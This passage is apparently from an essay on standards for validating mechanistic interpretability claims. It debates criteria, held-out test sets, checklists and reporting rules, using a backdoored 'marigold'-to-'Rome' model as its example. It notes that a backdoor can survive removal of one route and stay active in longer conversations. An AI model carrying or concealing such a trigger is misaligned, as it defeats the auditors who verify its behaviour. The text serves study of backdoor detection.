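Some researchers doubt that internal criteria deserve this much effort. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that success on well-chosen tasks matters more. Neel Nanda knows the problems with internal evidence, having co-written the studies of self-repair and misleading patches described earlier. If steering makes a model more honest on realistic tasks that weren't used to develop the method, it is useful even if the researchers have mislabeled the direction. Tasks can also expose failures that internal criteria would miss. In AuditBench, several tools that read or changed activations helped the auditor less than good prompting did.

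The history of medicine gives this view some support. Antibiotic trials did more than Marshall's experiment on himself to show that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers. According to Gradmann, the evolutionary biologist Paul Ewald went further and recommended assuming that any sufficiently common disease is infectious, and trying treatments on that basis before anyone had identified a microbe.

Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define what counts as successful steering and check that the test tasks resemble how people will use the model. That is correct, but a careful pragmatist would do both anyway. The better reply is that the two sides are often judging different claims. "This vector reduced flattery by 30 points on these tasks" is not about a mechanism, so it doesn't have to meet any of the six criteria. "We removed the backdoor" covers inputs that nobody has tested. A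 developer could block one route from "marigold" to "Rome", pass every test, and leave a second route that works in longer conversations.

The antibiotic trials also tested a mechanism, since they applied the necessity criterion to patients. I think the pragmatists are right that most claims of usefulness don't need to meet the criteria, and that researchers should often claim only that a method is useful. The criteria are for people who claim to know why a method works, or who rely on that explanation to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

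### Fixed lists and changing questions

Hu and colleagues object to fixed lists for a different reason, which is that researchers usually choose a unit, such as an attention head, before they know whether it is the right one. They could then run every test on the list on that head without asking whether the computation belongs to a larger group of parts. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, found features that were often unstable individually, although the subspaces they occupied were reproducible.

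This is good advice for doing research, but it creates a problem for reporting results, because someone who changes the unit, the layer and the measure after each disappointing result will probably find a combination that works by chance. Eftekharizadeh divides the questions into sets to prevent this. Researchers can revise their methods freely on the first sets, but they analyze the final set only once, and if the method fails there, they can't try another on the same questions. They can therefore follow Hu and colleagues while exploring and still run a fixed test at the end.

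### False assurance

A list of criteria can also make a weak claim look strong. Koch's postulates lent authority to Rosenow's claim about streptococcus, and a circuit that satisfied 27 conditions would look even more convincing. The effect in Eftekharizadeh's experiment would have passed a checklist that required only a comparison between the researchers' direction and a random one, because they had made that comparison.

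Lan and colleagues want their guidelines to be "guides, not doctrines", and Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real assumptions from boilerplate. Busy reviewers will still be tempted to count ticked boxes, so it would help if papers reported the result of each check instead. The statement "we used a random control" hides a problem that would be obvious if the paper reported that the random control produced 10% of the effect and the scrambled control 70%. Rosenow's readers would similarly have learned more from a detailed description of the paralysis than from a statement that he had reproduced the disease.

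### Closed weights, cost and credit

Outsiders can't ablate a head in a model whose weights a company keeps private. Only OpenAI could run the experiments on GPT-4o's toxic-persona feature, for instance, and everyone else had to look for similar features in other models. A company could let outside researchers specify the tests and publish all the results, including failures. This would be less convincing than access to the weights, but better than the company choosing its own controls after seeing the results.

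The compute needed for a test depends mainly on the criterion. For the marigold head, measuring the behavior in four conditions on 200 prompts takes 800 short answers. Repeating the ablation and the addition with 40 comparable heads takes another 16,000, which requires little compute for a small model. Testing transfer to a new pretraining run means training the model again, which most academic groups can afford only for small models. Making this test compulsory would stop them from publishing, and everyone else's claims would remain in doubt too, since even large companies rarely train the same model twice.

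Credit for checking claims may be harder to arrange than computing time. Lan and colleagues point out that checking part of someone else's paper brings little prestige, while conference deadlines reward new results. They suggest a platform with public profiles that record people's reviews, replications and failed experiments, in the hope that employers will count them, but it has no user base yet. A researcher who reports three failed controls may lose out to one who never ran them, so voluntary disclosure penalizes careful researchers unless journals and conferences ask everyone for the same information.

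Researchers have not yet agreed on the criteria. Lan and colleagues write that no approach is both widely accepted and consistently enforced. Lin and Liu have asked NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, to add their rule to submission checklists, and Bugaud has released a checklist for authors. None of the six proposals seems to have become a requirement at any conference, journal, laboratory or institute. Regulators add little pressure. According to Lan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, but does not specify a method.

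Some researchers already run several of the tests without a rule requiring them. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and checked the results in three ways. On six tasks with published circuits, the program found 42 of the 44 heads that earlier studies had named. Removing its circuits almost completely eliminated the behaviors, and random circuits of the same size could not reproduce them. The comparison with random circuits is a control for sufficiency, but it doesn't show whether removing an equally large random set of connections would also have eliminated the behaviors. A common reporting format would make this missing control easier to notice.

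### A minimal reporting rule

Researchers who disagree about which criteria a claim must pass could still agree on what its authors should report. Biologists have a precedent in MIAME, a 2001 standard that Lan and colleagues cite. It specifies the minimum information that others need to interpret and repeat a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. A similar rule for mechanisms could ask for six things:

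1. The claim in the fixed form given earlier, naming the model, inputs, mechanism, behavior and naive model.
2. For each of the six criteria, whether the claim passed, failed or was not tested.
3. The raw measurements, the number of prompts, the method of removal and the dose.
4. The result of the strongest control, next to the main result.
5. Which prompts and models the researchers used to find the mechanism, and which they saved for the final test.
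6. The most doubtful assumption, and a finding that would count against the claim.

The second item differs from the rule in Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria*, which asks authors to name the method and value for each criterion that a claim *satisfies*. Readers also need to know which criteria the claim failed and which ones nobody tested.

A report on the marigold model could fit in a paragraph. On 200 landmark questions containing "marigold", the fine-tuned model answers "Rome" 80% of the time. Mean-ablating one head lowers this to 20%, while ablating any one of 40 comparable heads lowers it by at most 6 points. The naive model answers "Rome" 2% of the time, and adding the head's output at its normal strength raises this to 41%. The researchers found the head using 100 other questions. They have not tested recovery or transfer. They are least sure of their assumption that the head responds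 to "marigold" in particular, and they would withdraw the claim if its output on prompts containing "tulip" worked just as well.
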